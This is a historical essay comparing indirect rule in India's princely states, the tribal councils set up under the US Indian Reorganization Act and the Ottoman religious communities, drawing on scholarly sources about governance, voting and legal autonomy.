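The rulers of Baroda and Hyderabad both received the highest salute, 21 guns, but they governed very differently. Baroda, in western India, had about 2.2 million people in the 1890s. It introduced compulsory primary education in 1892, probably before any other part of India. The British did not pass a compulsory education act for the nearby Central Provinces until 1920.

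Baroda's history also complicates Iyer's account of deposed rulers. In 1875 the British removed its ruler, Malhar Rao, for misrule and replaced him with an adopted boy, Sayajirao III, who grew up to introduce the school reforms. Baroda became one of the best-governed states because the British had chosen a good replacement.

Hyderabad's ruler, the Nizam, left much of the Telangana countryside to powerful landlords, who made villagers work without pay. A communist-led peasant revolt began there in 1946 and lasted until 1951. Telangana later became a Maoist stronghold, which fits Mukherjee's argument about indirect rule. But the earlier revolt may also have helped the Maoists by leaving behind experienced activists.

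Villagers in Baroda had no more legal power over their prince, Sayajirao, than villagers in Hyderabad had over theirs. He gave his subjects schools, but they could not have forced a less generous successor to do the same.

### The end of the princely states

When Britain left India in August 1947, its treaties with the princes lapsed. Each ruler had to decide whether to join India or Pakistan, and his subjects had no legal say in the choice. India at first asked the princes to hand over only defense, foreign affairs and communications, most of which Britain had already controlled. Nearly all the states within its borders had joined by independence.

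Three states caused serious conflict. The Muslim ruler of Junagadh, a mostly Hindu state, chose Pakistan, and India took control in November 1947. The Hindu ruler of Kashmir, where most people were Muslim, put off choosing until fighters from Pakistan invaded, then joined India. The two countries went to war over Kashmir and still dispute it. The Nizam of Hyderabad wanted independence, but the Indian army took over his state in September 1948.

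Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible for the states, and his chief official, V. P. Menon, persuaded and pressured the princes to give up their remaining powers. They merged small states into neighboring provinces or combined them into larger units. By 1950 the former states had the same legal and political system as the rest of India.

In return, the government promised the princes annual payments, called privy purses, and let them keep their titles. Many went into politics, and some were elected to national or state office. In 1970 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government tried to end the payments by withdrawing its recognition of the princes, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. Parliament amended the constitution in 1971 to abolish the payments and the princes' official status.

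## The United States: tribal councils under the Indian Reorganization Act

Like Britain in India, the United States first dealt with many of the peoples on its frontiers by treaty. Congress stopped making treaties with Indian tribes in 1871, and over the next six decades federal officials weakened or suppressed many tribal governments. In 1934 the Indian Reorganization Act changed this policy by helping tribes set up elected councils. The councils were a form of indirect rule because federal officials had to approve many of their decisions. But unlike most colonial subjects, tribal members could vote on whether to accept the system.

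### Reservations before 1934

The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into plots for individual Indians and open the "surplus" land to white settlers. Many Indians later sold or lost their plots. Indian landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to roughly 50 million in 1934. When an owner died, the heirs often inherited the land jointly, so after two generations a plot could have too many owners for anyone to farm it.

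The Office of Indian Affairs, now the Bureau of Indian Affairs, ran the reservations through local superintendents. *The Birth of the Reservation* (Biolsi 1995) describes how officials came to record the Lakota of South Dakota as individuals whose interests they could predict and manipulate. Haas (1947), the Indian Service's own chief lawyer, wrote in *Ten Years of Tribal Government Under I. R. A.* that some officials stayed away from tribal council meetings and kept Indian leaders uninformed. He compared their attitude to that of a colonial administrator who feels a duty toward "an inferior people."

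John Collier, a social reformer who became Commissioner of Indian Affairs in 1933, wanted to end allotment and restore tribal government. He later claimed most of the credit for the act, but the political scientist Elmer Rusco found in *A Fateful Time* (2000) that other people had shaped much of it. According to Clemmer's (2002) review of Rusco's book, the proposal for governing councils came in 1932 from a civil liberties committee chaired by the lawyer Nathan Margold. Senator Burton Wheeler disliked parts of the bill's long first draft and told Collier's deputy in a private meeting which provisions he would accept. Representative Edgar Howard added the rule that tribes could vote to reject the act, and Collier feared that they would.

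### From the first vote to the charter

A tribe first voted on whether the act should apply to it. Members aged 21 or over who lived on the reservation could vote, and some absent members could vote by mail. *Getting Out the Vote* (White, 2024) notes that the Pueblo of Isleta excluded women, citing custom, and that Collier lowered the turnout requirement so that its vote would count. A tribe that rejected the act could not vote again unless Congress passed a special law. Officials promised that such a tribe would keep its existing rights, but one official text said that tribes that did not organize "will merely drift to the rear of the great advance."

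If the act applied to a tribe, a committee of its members could draft a constitution with help from the Department of the Interior. The Secretary of the Interior had to call a vote if the committee or a third of the tribe's adults asked for one. The constitution took effect if a majority voted for it, at least 30 percent of eligible members took part, and the Secretary approved the text. If the vote failed, the tribe could try again.

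A tribe could then ask for a business charter, which its members also had to ratify. The charter made the tribe a corporation that could sign contracts, buy land and borrow from a federal loan fund. But the corporation could not sell or mortgage reservation land, or lease it for more than ten years. Most charters let the tribe ask to end some of the Secretary's supervision after a fixed period. If he refused, two-thirds of the eligible voters could overrule him.

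### How tribes voted

Between 1934 and 1936, 181 tribes with 129,750 people accepted the act and 77 tribes with 86,365 people rejected it. The Navajo made up about half of the people in the tribes that rejected it. By 1947, 93 tribes had adopted constitutions and 73 had charters.

*Indian Reorganization Act*, an encyclopedia article, calls the turnout poor. About 38,000 people voted for the act, out of roughly 97,000 who were eligible. But turnout varied greatly, as Haas's figures for some of the larger reservations show:

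| Reservation | Eligible voters | For | Against | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flathead, Montana | 1,218 | 494 | 166 | 54% |
| Crow, Montana | 982 | 112 | 689 | 82% |
| Pine Ridge, South Dakota | 4,075 | 1,169 | 1,095 | 56% |
| Rosebud, South Dakota | 3,126 | 843 | 424 | 41% |
| Sisseton, South Dakota | 1,170 | 266 | 335 | 51% |
| Hopi, Arizona | no figure | 519 | 299 | unknown |
| Navajo, Arizona and New Mexico | 15,900 | 7,608 | 7,992 | 98% |

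At first, officials in effect counted people who did not vote as accepting the act. The act exempted a reservation if "a majority of the adult Indians, voting at a special election" rejected it. The phrase could mean a majority of the voters or a majority of all the adults, and officials chose the second reading. At Sisseton, 335 people voted against the act and 266 for it, but the 335 were fewer than half of the 1,170 eligible adults. In *Hopis, Western Shoshones, and Southern Utes*, Clemmer (1986) counts 17 tribes that came under the act in this way although most voters had opposed it.

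In June 1935, Congress changed the rule for both past and future elections. A majority of those voting would now decide, as long as at least 30 percent of eligible members voted. This changed the Sisseton result to a rejection. If turnout was below 30 percent, the act still applied, even if everyone who voted opposed it.

### What the Secretary could veto

The 1936 Hopi constitution shows how much control the federal government kept. The table is based on the Office of Indian Affairs' *Constitution and By-Laws of the Hopi Tribe* (1937).

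| Council decision | Federal approval |
|---|---|
| Hiring a lawyer | Secretary approved the choice and the fee |
| Charging businesses license fees | Required |
| Making laws on public order and setting up courts | Required |
| Removing harmful outsiders from the reservation | Required |
| Amending the constitution | Secretary called the vote and approved the result |
| Spending the council's own fund | Not required |
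| Refusing to sell or lease tribal land | Not required |

Suppose the council passed a law against selling alcohol. The local superintendent had ten days to approve or reject it. If he approved it, the law took effect, but the Secretary could still veto it "for any reason" within ninety days of its passage. If the superintendent rejected it, the council could appeal, but the law failed unless the Secretary approved it in writing within the same ninety days.

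A tribal council's strongest power was to block the sale or lease of tribal land, which it could do without anyone's permission. It needed approval to make a criminal law. Unlike chiefs in French Africa and the Congo, it did not have to deliver a quota of taxes, crops or workers. Outsiders most often wanted its consent to a lease.

### The Hopi boycott

The Hopi lived in about a dozen self-governing villages in Arizona, many led by a hereditary *kikmongwi*, and had no government above the village. After they voted to accept the act, Collier sent the writer and anthropologist Oliver La Farge to help draft a constitution in the summer of 1936. La Farge found that conservative Hopi expressed opposition by staying away from a vote and could not see why officials had not counted their absence as a no.

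In October the constitution passed by 651 votes to 104. The historian Wilcomb Washburn put turnout at about half, using an estimate of 1,566 eligible voters. Clemmer thinks turnout was much lower, because the government's count of the Hopi population jumped from about 2,600 in 1935 to 3,101 in 1936. Turnout almost certainly met the 30 percent minimum, since it would have fallen short only if more than four-fifths of those 3,101 people were eligible adults. But even by Washburn's estimate, only 42 percent of eligible Hopi voted for the constitution.

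The Hopi constitution gave the villages a good deal of protection. They kept control of farmland, inheritance and family disputes. Each village remained under its *kikmongwi*, or traditional leader, until it chose another form of government, and he had to certify its representatives on the council. Ben Nuvamsa, a former Hopi chairman, writes in *Hopi Tumalhoymuy Tutuveniam* (Beyond the Mesas, 2011) that Hopi leaders had told La Farge to protect the villages' sovereignty and had made sure the constitution was not a template.

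Several villages boycotted the Hopi Tribal Council. It became inactive, and the Interior Department recognized it again in 1955. Over the next thirty years, at least four villages at any given time refused to send representatives. Sometimes six refused, which together held half the Hopi population. In 1985 the council went nine months without enough members present to do business. Four villages still have no representative, according to the Hopi Tribe's *Tribal Government*.

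The council mattered because outsiders needed a body that could legally act for all the Hopi. In the 1960s it issued permits for oil, gas and coal. Its lawyer, John Boyden, received a fee of $1 million in 1964, a third of what the council had earned from oil and gas exploration leases. Boyden also helped write the 1974 law that divided a reservation the Hopi had largely lost to Navajo use and returned half of it to them. About 7,500 Navajo had to move. Washburn credits the council's existence for this law, and Clemmer agrees that it would not have passed without a council, so even Hopi who had never accepted the council gained land because of it.

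### The Lakota councils

Pine Ridge, a Lakota reservation in South Dakota, accepted the act by only 74 votes. Its constitution took effect in 1936. The Indian Office had largely written the document, according to a review of Akim Reinhardt's *Ruling Pine Ridge* in ICT, a Native American news outlet. Most of the people known as "full-bloods," who tended to follow older Lakota ways, stayed away from the vote in protest. "Mixed-bloods" then dominated the new government.

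In *Organizing the Lakota* (1992), Biolsi studied Pine Ridge and neighboring Rosebud from 1933 to 1945. He argues that the Indian Office designed the new governments but kept control of rations, relief jobs and credit, which people needed most. The councils had offices and elections but could do little for a family that was short of food, and people blamed them for policies they could not change.

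Biolsi traces the later crisis of authority in Lakota government to this weakness. In 1973, Oglala Lakota opponents of the tribal chairman and American Indian Movement activists occupied the village of Wounded Knee, on Pine Ridge, for 71 days.

In a review of *Organizing the Lakota*, the historian Clow (1993) objects that Biolsi makes the Lakota look too submissive. When Rosebud's council banned peyote, a cactus used in some religious ceremonies, the Indian Office overruled it. Biolsi treats this as evidence of dependency, but Clow points out that the council had defied federal control. Clow adds that four of South Dakota's nine reservations rejected the act and only three of the other five later approved a charter.

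Clow is right about how willing the Lakota were to resist. But the peyote ban supports Biolsi's larger point about power, since the council passed the law it wanted and a federal office cancelled it. The long gap between the 1930s and 1973 is a bigger problem for Biolsi's argument. A weak council alone would not have produced the occupation, which disputes over that chairman's conduct also helped cause.

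### Why the Navajo voted no

The Navajo had a tribal council before the act. An 1891 law required a council speaking for the Indians concerned to authorize leases of certain Indian lands, so the government created the Navajo council in 1922 to approve oil leases.

In 1933 federal officials began reducing the Navajo's sheep and goat herds, which they blamed for overgrazing and soil erosion. Families lived off these animals, but Collier had pressed the council into agreeing to the cuts. In June 1935 the Navajo rejected the act by 384 votes. If Haas's count of eligible voters is right, nearly all of them voted.

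Haas was too dismissive in blaming the vote on false rumors that accepting the act would mean confiscation of the herds. The government was already taking animals, and section 6 of the act required the Secretary to limit livestock to the number the land could support. If the voters made a mistake, it was to think that a no vote would stop the reductions, which continued.

After the Navajo rejected the act, their council continued to operate under rules issued by the Interior Department, and the Navajo Nation still has no constitution under the act. This helped it in 1985, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Navajo could tax a mining company without the Secretary of the Interior's approval, because no federal law required that approval. Many tribes that had accepted the act had written such a requirement into their constitutions.

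### Were the councils puppet governments?

Clemmer quotes a critic who called the new system a Western style of democracy "without the democracy." *Developing Effective Processes of American Indian Constitutional and Governmental Reform* calls the constitutions foreign "boilerplate" that often conflicted with older ways of sharing power, and argues that tribes adopted them too quickly.

Rusco disputed part of this charge. He found that the Indian Office had considered sending tribes a model constitution but decided to use an outline. The lawyer Felix Cohen, who helped write the act, opposed "sending out canned constitutions from Washington" and recommended that tribes keep useful traditions. But David Wilkins, who edited Cohen's 1934 memorandum on the subject, found that some tribes apparently did receive a model, according to Turtle Talk's *The Myth of the Model IRA Constitution?* Haas acknowledged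 that many clauses were "substantially the same," though he saw wide differences in membership rules, the form of government and the extent of federal supervision.

Rusco's evidence weakens the claim that Washington dictated every constitution. It does not address the complaint about approval clauses, which could leave a council with little power even if its constitution was carefully drafted. The Hopi case also shows that people might reject a council whose constitution had been written with their villages in mind.

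"Puppet" is too strong a word for most councils. Unlike the warrant chiefs of southeastern Nigeria, councillors did not owe their positions to a government certificate. Some councils also achieved practical results. The Makah council in Washington State spent roughly $60,000 to buy an abandoned construction camp and rehouse about 250 people there. Haas reported that a few councillors had misused money or favored relatives, but that federal officials still made some economic plans with little or no Indian participation. The historian Rosier quotes the Blackfeet leader Earl Old Person, who in 1966 called the act the "first breakthrough" because it let tribes adopt constitutions for managing their own affairs.

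How well a council worked also depended on what had existed before. Clemmer considers the Southern Ute of Colorado the act's clearest success among the three peoples he compared. They already had a single recognized chief, and voters chose his son as the first council chairman. In 1938 the government returned 200,000 acres to them, some containing oil and gas. The Western Shoshone of Nevada also had a chief and wanted one government, but officials insisted that they were too scattered to be a tribe and split them among several governments. Clemmer contrasts them with the Hopi, whom the government made into a tribe against their wishes.

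### Cohen's doctrine of inherent powers

Cohen's most lasting contribution was a legal argument about where tribal powers came from. He and Margold, who had become the Interior Department's chief lawyer, developed it in 1934 from a century of court decisions. *The Scope of Tribal Self-Government*, a chapter of Cohen's handbook on federal Indian law, sets it out in three steps:

1. A tribe begins with all the powers of a sovereign state.
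2. Conquest ends its external powers, such as making treaties with foreign nations, and makes it subject to Congress. It keeps its power to govern itself internally.
3. Treaties and acts of Congress can limit this power, but the tribe keeps whatever they have not expressly taken away.

In *Talton v. Mayes* (1896), a man convicted in a Cherokee court argued that his indictment by a five-person grand jury violated the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court held that the amendment restrained only the federal government. The Cherokee had governed themselves before the Constitution existed, so their courts' power did not come from it. This reasoning gave individuals less protection against their own tribal governments. Congress partly filled this gap in 1968 by applying most of the Bill of Rights to tribal governments.

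Under the doctrine, tribal councils differ from the Native Authorities of British Africa, whose legal powers came from colonial ordinances. A tribe's lawyer could argue that the tribe had never lost a power that the law did not mention, whereas a British official could conclude that a chief did not have it. The Hopi constitution accordingly refers both to powers "which the Tribe now has under existing law" and to those granted by the act.

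The doctrine mattered little in the 1930s, when the Secretary could veto much of what a council did. Congress could also take away any tribal power without the tribe's consent. But tribes later used the doctrine in court to defend their right to tax and make their own laws. Mamdani's view of reservations as an early model of indirect rule fits the superintendents and their vetoes better than it fits this doctrine, which gave tribes a legal basis for independence.

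### The effect on incomes

Frye and Parker (2021), in *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations*, compared reservations under the act with those that had stayed outside it and had more autonomy. In 2016, income per person was 12 to 15 percent higher on the more autonomous reservations, even after the researchers accounted for income in the 1930s. But incomes also varied more among these reservations, and the risk of doing badly was greater. Federal oversight may therefore have held back many tribes while protecting a few from serious mistakes.

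Tribes chose whether to accept the act, so those that rejected it might have prospered for other reasons. An earlier paper by Frye, *The Indian Reorganization Act, Tribal Sovereignty, and Economic Development*, tried to deal with this problem by looking only at tribes with close votes, because those that narrowly accepted the act were probably similar to those that narrowly rejected it. He found that income per person in 1990 was more than 40 percent lower on reservations under the act.

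The difference between 40 percent and 12 to 15 percent is large, and the two studies differ in method and date. Many of the original votes also took place in tiny communities, where one family could decide a close election. The evidence is better for the direction of the effect than for its size. The Hoover Institution's *Self-Governance Increased Long-Run Income Growth on American Indian Reservations* (2022) says that oversight under the act "suppressed growth" for most tribes, which is a stronger claim than these comparisons support. Tribes outside the act were also subject to federal control, since the government still held much of their land in trust.

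### Removing the approval clauses

Congress has gradually reduced the Secretary of the Interior's powers under the *Indian Reorganization Act*. Since 1988 the Secretary has had 45 days to act on a constitution that voters have adopted, and can reject it only if it conflicts with federal law. In 2000 Congress removed the requirement that the Secretary approve a tribe's choice of lawyer and the lawyer's fee. A 2004 amendment confirmed that tribes could adopt constitutions by their own procedures.

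These changes did not automatically amend existing constitutions. A tribe whose constitution requires federal approval of its laws has to amend it to remove the requirement. If the constitution also requires a federal election for amendments, the tribe must first hold another federal election. The Hopi were still following this procedure in 2017, when the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Notice and Rules of Election* required members to register with a federal election board to vote on proposed amendments.

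## The Ottoman Empire: self-government of religious communities

The Ottoman Empire lasted from about 1300 to 1922. Until it conquered Syria and Egypt in 1516–17, most of its subjects were Christians. Its Muslim sultans let Christian and Jewish clergy govern some of the affairs of their own communities. Unlike an emir in Northern Nigeria, who ruled a territory and lived off its taxes, a patriarch or rabbi had authority only over people of his own faith, whose neighbours were often under a different authority.

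Historians call a recognized religious community of this kind a millet. Most specialists now reject the long-held view that a uniform "millet system" governed the empire's Christians and Jews from the fifteenth century onward.

### Protection and lower status

Islamic law treated Christians and Jews as *dhimmis*, people whom a Muslim ruler had promised to protect. In return they accepted Muslim rule and paid the *jizya*, a head tax on adult men. Muslim jurists took the detailed terms from the Pact of Umar, a text that tradition attributes to a seventh-century caliph. Masters (2013) lists its main restrictions in *The limits of tolerance*. Non-Muslims could not build new churches or synagogues, ring bells, hold religious processions in public or own Muslim slaves. A Muslim man could marry a Christian or Jewish woman, but a Christian or Jewish man could not marry a Muslim. Non-Muslims also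 had to dress differently, and later versions of the pact forbade them to ride horses.

In practice, the rules were often looser. According to Masters, the head tax was seldom ruinous, because the rate depended on a man's ability to pay. But officials often assessed a whole community at once, so its leaders had to make up the difference when members avoided paying. Some Christians and Jews held tax-collecting contracts that the law reserved for Muslims.

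Religious communities ran their own worship, schools and charities, and had their own rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance. Braude (2014), in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire*, describes the state's attitude as "at best benign neglect." But the state intervened when it needed people. In the fifteenth century it forcibly moved Greeks, Jews, Armenians and Turks to repopulate Constantinople. From the late fourteenth century until the seventeenth, it also drafted Christian boys, perhaps one in forty, mostly from the Balkan countryside, and bishops could not refuse. The boys became Muslims and trained for the army or the administration, where a few rose to the highest offices.

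### How a patriarch got and lost his office

The most important Christian leader was the Greek Orthodox patriarch of Constantinople. A synod, or council of senior clergy, elected him. He then needed a *berat*, the sultan's deed of appointment, and had to pay for it. The historian Halil İnalcık compared him to the head of a craft guild, whom the members elected and the sultan confirmed. A deed needed renewal when a new sultan took the throne. In 1695 the patriarch of Peć, who led the Serbian church, complained that he could not collect alms because the new sultan had not renewed his deed.

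Kenanoglu (2011) argues in *Is Millet System a Reality or a Myth?* that the state treated the patriarch as a tax farmer, someone who pays for the right to collect revenue. The deed listed the dues he could collect, such as alms, church fees and part of the estates of dead clergy, and he owed the treasury a fixed sum each year. Officials called a bishop's authority over his diocese an *iltizam*, the word for a tax farm, and a branch of the finance department kept the records of bishops' appointments. The patriarch got most of his income from his bishops, who collected it from their parishes, so ordinary Christians ultimately paid for his appointment.

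The patriarch could excommunicate people, bar them from church and deny them burial. His deed let him punish them "in accordance with their rites," which Kenanoglu interprets as spiritual penalties and discipline within the church. That reading may be right in law, but it understates the patriarch's power, because families needed a priest for every wedding and funeral and so had good reason to fear excommunication.

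Ordinary members of the church could not vote for the patriarch or dismiss him, but rich laymen had more influence. Between 1600 and 1800 the Phanariotes, wealthy Greek families in Istanbul, manipulated the choice of patriarch to suit their rivalries. The government gained from these contests because it received a payment for every new appointment. The historian Steven Runciman counted 61 changes of patriarch between 1595 and 1695, but only 31 men held the office because many lost it and later regained it.

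The sultan could execute a patriarch as well as dismiss him. When Greeks revolted in 1821, Patriarch Gregory V excommunicated the rebels, but the government still held him responsible for his community and hanged him at the gate of the patriarchate on Easter Sunday.

### Why Christians and Jews went to Islamic courts

Christians and Jews could take disputes to their own clergy, but many went before a *qadi*, an Islamic judge, mainly because his decisions were binding. Kenanoglu compared the wording of official orders and found that judges "settle" a dispute, while patriarchs only "reconcile" the two sides, and only if both agree. The patriarch was therefore of little use to a merchant trying to recover a debt from an unwilling neighbor. Even clergy registered contracts with the qadi. According to Masters, the qadi's court also accepted non-Muslims' testimony, except where it would lead to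 criminal punishment for a Muslim.

Rabbinic and Islamic law could also produce different results. Suppose a Jewish father died leaving two sons, a daughter and 900 silver coins. Under rabbinic law the sons inherited everything, though they owed their sister support and a dowry. Under Islamic law she received half a brother's share, or 180 coins. Clergy tried to forbid the use of Islamic courts, but Fujinami (2023), in *Legal pluralism for whose sake?*, notes that people still went to them, and that the ban was sometimes the reason they went.

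Kenanoglu goes further and argues that non-Muslims had no real courts of their own and went to the qadi because they had no choice. This is hard to reconcile with his own evidence that clergy opposed their going, since the clergy would hardly have objected if they had no courts to offer instead. Braude, more cautiously, accepts that communal tribunals existed but thinks legal autonomy may have made little practical difference. Few of the tribunals' records survive, so nobody can say how many people preferred each kind of court.

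### Did the system begin in 1453?

According to *Burying the Millet System* (Ueno, 2025), Alford Carleton proposed the theory of a millet system in 1937, and H. A. R. Gibb and Harold Bowen popularized it twenty years later. In their account, after Mehmed II conquered Constantinople in 1453, he gave a new patriarch authority over every Orthodox Christian in the empire. He then made similar arrangements for the Armenians, under their own patriarch, and for the Jews, under a chief rabbi.

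In his 1982 essay "Foundation Myths of the Millet System," Benjamin Braude argued that later generations had invented much of this story. The Ottomans had ruled Christians for almost 150 years by 1453. The Armenians had no patriarchate in Constantinople before the conquest, and many of them ignored or opposed the new one. The chief rabbi's authority probably never extended beyond the capital, and the office lapsed in the early sixteenth century. Braude also argued that before the nineteenth century officials seldom used the word *millet* for the empire's own non-Muslims. He concluded that the Ottomans had made local arrangements that varied by time and place.

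Kenanoglu agrees that there was no millet system but rejects part of Braude's evidence. He cites documents from as early as the sixteenth century that call Ethiopian, Coptic and Syriac Christians millets. He also objects to Kevork Bardakjian's argument that the title "patriarch of Istanbul" limited the Armenian patriarch to the city and its surroundings. The Greek patriarch had a similar title but had authority over a bishop in Ankara. Kenanoglu is right that a title proves little, but the Greek example does not show how far the Armenian patriarch's power extended.

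Later research on the word *millet* suggests that both positions are too simple. Osaka Metropolitan University (2026) summarizes Ueno's study of the finance department's registers of bishops and other Ottoman documents. *Millet* appeared in earlier centuries, but it vaguely meant a religion or a people. Throughout the eighteenth century, the patriarchs' deeds used *taife*, or "group," for their flocks. *Millet* became more common from about 1805, first for the Armenians. Ueno thinks the Armenian patriarchate liked the word because it now suggested a nation. The Orthodox patriarchate may have avoided it for the same reason, since its flock included Serbs, Bulgarians and Arabs as well as Greeks. These motives are Ueno's inference, but the difference in timing supports it.

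Ueno places the main change in the late seventeenth century rather than in 1453. Until then the government had mostly wanted money from the churches. It then began to worry about Catholic missionaries, and strengthened the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs in Istanbul so that they could stop their people from converting. The patriarchs' empire-wide religious authority was therefore partly a result of Ottoman policy, much as some paramount chiefs in Africa owed their wide powers to colonial governments.

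### Why the arrangement kept the peace

The sociologist Karen Barkey explains why the empire had long periods with little violence between religious groups. Her *Outline for a Discussion on Toleration* (2015) defines toleration as "more or less absence of persecution." Toleration in this sense did not require the state to treat groups as equals or value their beliefs. Rulers could have persecuted them but chose not to, often because restraint was useful.

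In the fourteenth-century Balkans, Christians greatly outnumbered the Ottomans, who needed their cooperation. The sultans took Christian warriors into their army and gave other Christians privileges. Muslim dervishes, or mystics, settled among Christians and shared some holy places with them. Later, the heads of the religious communities bargained with the state over taxes and autonomy. In *The Ottoman Millet System*, Barkey and George Gavrilis call these negotiations ad hoc, a view close to Braude's.

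Barkey's *Empire of Difference* (2008) also emphasizes the role of intermediaries between the state and the communities. A bishop or rabbi had reason to stop a quarrel before it spread, because he could lose his position if disorder broke out. The state also usually gave non-Muslims a fair hearing in court, so they had another way to settle grievances. Clear boundaries between groups helped keep order, since each group knew its rank and what it owed.

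Barkey thinks some sultans had more than tactical reasons for tolerating religious minorities. In one story, advisers asked Süleyman the Magnificent whether to destroy the Jews, and he pointed to a vase of flowers in which each color added to the beauty of the others. Barkey takes the story from a study of a sixteenth-century German traveler, so it is weak evidence of what the sultan thought. His dynasty tolerated Christians and Jews but persecuted Shi'a Muslim groups that it suspected of siding with Iran, its rival, which suggests that political calculation mattered more.

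Her explanation works best for the centuries when the state was strong and non-Muslims had few allies abroad. Both conditions were disappearing by the late eighteenth century. Russia defeated the Ottomans in 1774 and used the peace treaty to claim a right to protect Orthodox Christians in the empire. France made similar claims for Catholics. But patriarchs could still be very loyal. In 1798 the patriarch of Jerusalem published a tract in which he told Christians that God had raised up the Ottoman Empire to protect their faith, and warned them against French ideas of liberty.

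The Greek revolt of 1821 made the government suspicious of all its non-Muslim subjects. *Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno, 2025) studies the security measures that followed in the capital. Officials counted residents, introduced internal passports and relied on religious leaders to watch their own people. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Ottoman Empire’s religious ‘tolerance’ another form of control* (2025) presents this as evidence that apparent tolerance was a way to manage communities the state distrusted. That description fits the 1820s well, but it would be too narrow for the previous four centuries.

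### Equality and the community constitutions

In 1839 the Gülhane edict promised reforms that would apply to all subjects. *Brokers of Faith, Brokers of Empire* describes it as announcing the end of discrimination against non-Muslims in public life. A second edict, in 1856, opened government posts to people of every religion. At about the same time, the state replaced the old head tax with a fee that non-Muslims paid for exemption from military service.

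The 1856 edict made individuals more equal but also confirmed the privileges of religious communities. Fujinami writes that it "guaranteed – or rather invented" these privileges, which had varied from period to period. *Millet System*, an encyclopedia article, likewise says the reforms largely created the system they were supposed to regulate, because they were the first attempt to give all non-Muslim communities a uniform administration.

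The edict also required the communities to reorganize themselves, with laymen sharing control of their nonreligious affairs. The resulting regulations became known as the millet constitutions.

| Community | Regulations in force | Main body with lay members | Clergy | Laymen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek Orthodox | 1862 | Mixed council | 4 | 8 |
| Armenian | 1863 | General assembly | 20 | 120 |
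| Jewish | 1865 | General assembly | 20 | 60 |

Conservative clergy resented the change, which let laymen help supervise schools, hospitals and community money and take part in electing the patriarch. Bankers, merchants and professionals in Istanbul gained the most. Only 40 of the Armenian assembly's 120 lay members came from the provinces, although most Armenians were peasants in Anatolia. The government also kept its veto. In an Orthodox election, it could strike candidates from the list before voting began.

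By the 1880s the government wanted one legal system for everyone and tried to reduce the patriarch's jurisdiction. Greek lawyers defended that jurisdiction with the story of 1453. Miltiadis Karavokiros argued that Mehmed II had confirmed rights the church had held under the Byzantine emperors, and that every later sultan had respected them. Nikolaos Eleutheriadis, writing in 1909, claimed that Islamic law itself required the privileges, so no sultan or parliament could remove them. Both men looked for a source of authority older or higher than the current government, as Felix Cohen did in the United States with his doctrine of inherent tribal powers. Cohen could cite Supreme Court decisions, while the Greek lawyers relied partly on a history that modern scholars reject. Their use of the foundation story helps explain why it lasted so long.

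### The Bulgarian break

Language divided the Orthodox Christians under the patriarch. Most senior bishops were Greek or had adopted Greek culture, and by the mid-nineteenth century many Bulgarians wanted their own bishops and church services.

In 1870 the sultan created a separate Bulgarian church under an exarch, a rank below patriarch. Districts outside its original territory could join if two-thirds of their Orthodox inhabitants wanted to. A council in Constantinople condemned the new church in 1872 for dividing Christians by nationality, but the patriarch could not stop the sultan from taking away some of his church's members.

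The two-thirds rule gave Bulgarian villagers their first say over their religious leaders. It also made the choice of a bishop a declaration of nationality. In Macedonia, where the churches competed for villages, Greek and Bulgarian armed bands later used violence to make people change sides.

### When protection ended

Legal equality upset some Muslims who were used to ranking above their Christian neighbors, and foreign protection made Christians look disloyal. Christians were massacred in Aleppo in 1850 and Damascus in 1860, and fighting between Druze and Christians in Mount Lebanon in 1860 also ended in massacres. A review published by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2022) notes that the state tried to contain this violence. In the mid-1890s, under Sultan Abdülhamid II, mobs, soldiers and Kurdish irregulars killed at least 100,000 Armenians, and this time many officials allowed the killing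 or took part.

In April 1915, during the First World War, the government arrested hundreds of Armenian leaders in Istanbul. It then deported most of the Armenians of Anatolia toward the Syrian desert. Soldiers, gendarmes and armed bands massacred many of them, and others died of hunger and disease. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. In 1916 the government abolished the Armenian constitution and exiled the patriarch of Istanbul, who had been its intermediary with the Armenians.

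Barkey attributes the collapse of toleration to changes in the world economy and to modern ideas that upset the old balance between groups. This explains why the arrangement weakened, but not why the government chose to destroy the Armenians. War, the loss of most of the Balkans in 1912–13 and the ruling party's fear of Armenian separatism come closer to explaining that decision. The Armenian patriarch had schools, churches and an elected assembly but no army or territory, so his community's safety depended on the state that was now attacking it.

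The outcome varied by region. The historian Ussama Makdisi, whose work the Toynbee Prize Foundation review discusses, argues that many people in the Arab provinces came to accept equality between Muslims and non-Muslims.

### Groups and the dissenters within them

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka uses the millets to question what toleration should mean. He calls the system "a federation of theocracies." It protected each religious group from the others but gave individuals little freedom to question or leave their own religion. Kymlicka distinguishes "external protections," which shield a minority from the larger society, from "internal restrictions," which a group imposes on its own members. He thinks liberals can often support external protections but should generally reject internal restrictions.

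Armenian Catholics were Armenians who had accepted the authority of the pope, and the Armenian patriarch regarded them as deserters. In 1828 the government expelled thousands of them from Istanbul. They gained their own church organization in 1830, after France pressed their case. Armenian Protestants became a separate community in 1850, with British support. Dissenters could therefore escape one religious authority by forming another if a foreign power supported them. Leaving Islam was more dangerous, because it carried the death penalty until 1844, when the sultan promised Britain that he would stop the executions.

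Islamic courts weaken Kymlicka's criticism a little, because a Jewish daughter or an Orthodox debtor could take a case to them instead of to the clergy. But those courts applied Islamic law, so they did not help anyone who wanted to live outside religious authority altogether.

That problem still exists in countries that kept religious family law. Turkey replaced it with a civil code in 1926. Britain and France, which took over Palestine and Lebanon after the First World War, kept much of the Ottoman arrangement and adapted it. Like the codes of custom in colonial Africa, religious family laws often give women weaker rights than men.

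In Israel, rabbinical courts have exclusive control over marriage and divorce between Jews, and other recognized communities have their own courts. The country has no general civil marriage, so a Jew and a Christian cannot marry there. Couples can marry abroad and register the marriage when they return. A Jewish divorce requires the husband to give his wife a document called a *get*. If he refuses, a rabbinical court can penalize or even jail him, but it usually cannot end the marriage without his consent.

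Lebanon recognizes 18 religious communities, which between them use 15 family laws. A woman's rights to divorce, custody and inheritance can therefore depend on her sect. Many couples fly to Cyprus for a civil wedding, which Lebanon recognizes. In 2013 the government registered the civil marriage of Kholoud Succariyeh and Nidal Darwish, who had married inside Lebanon after having their religious affiliation removed from their civil records. Later governments refused to register most similar marriages.

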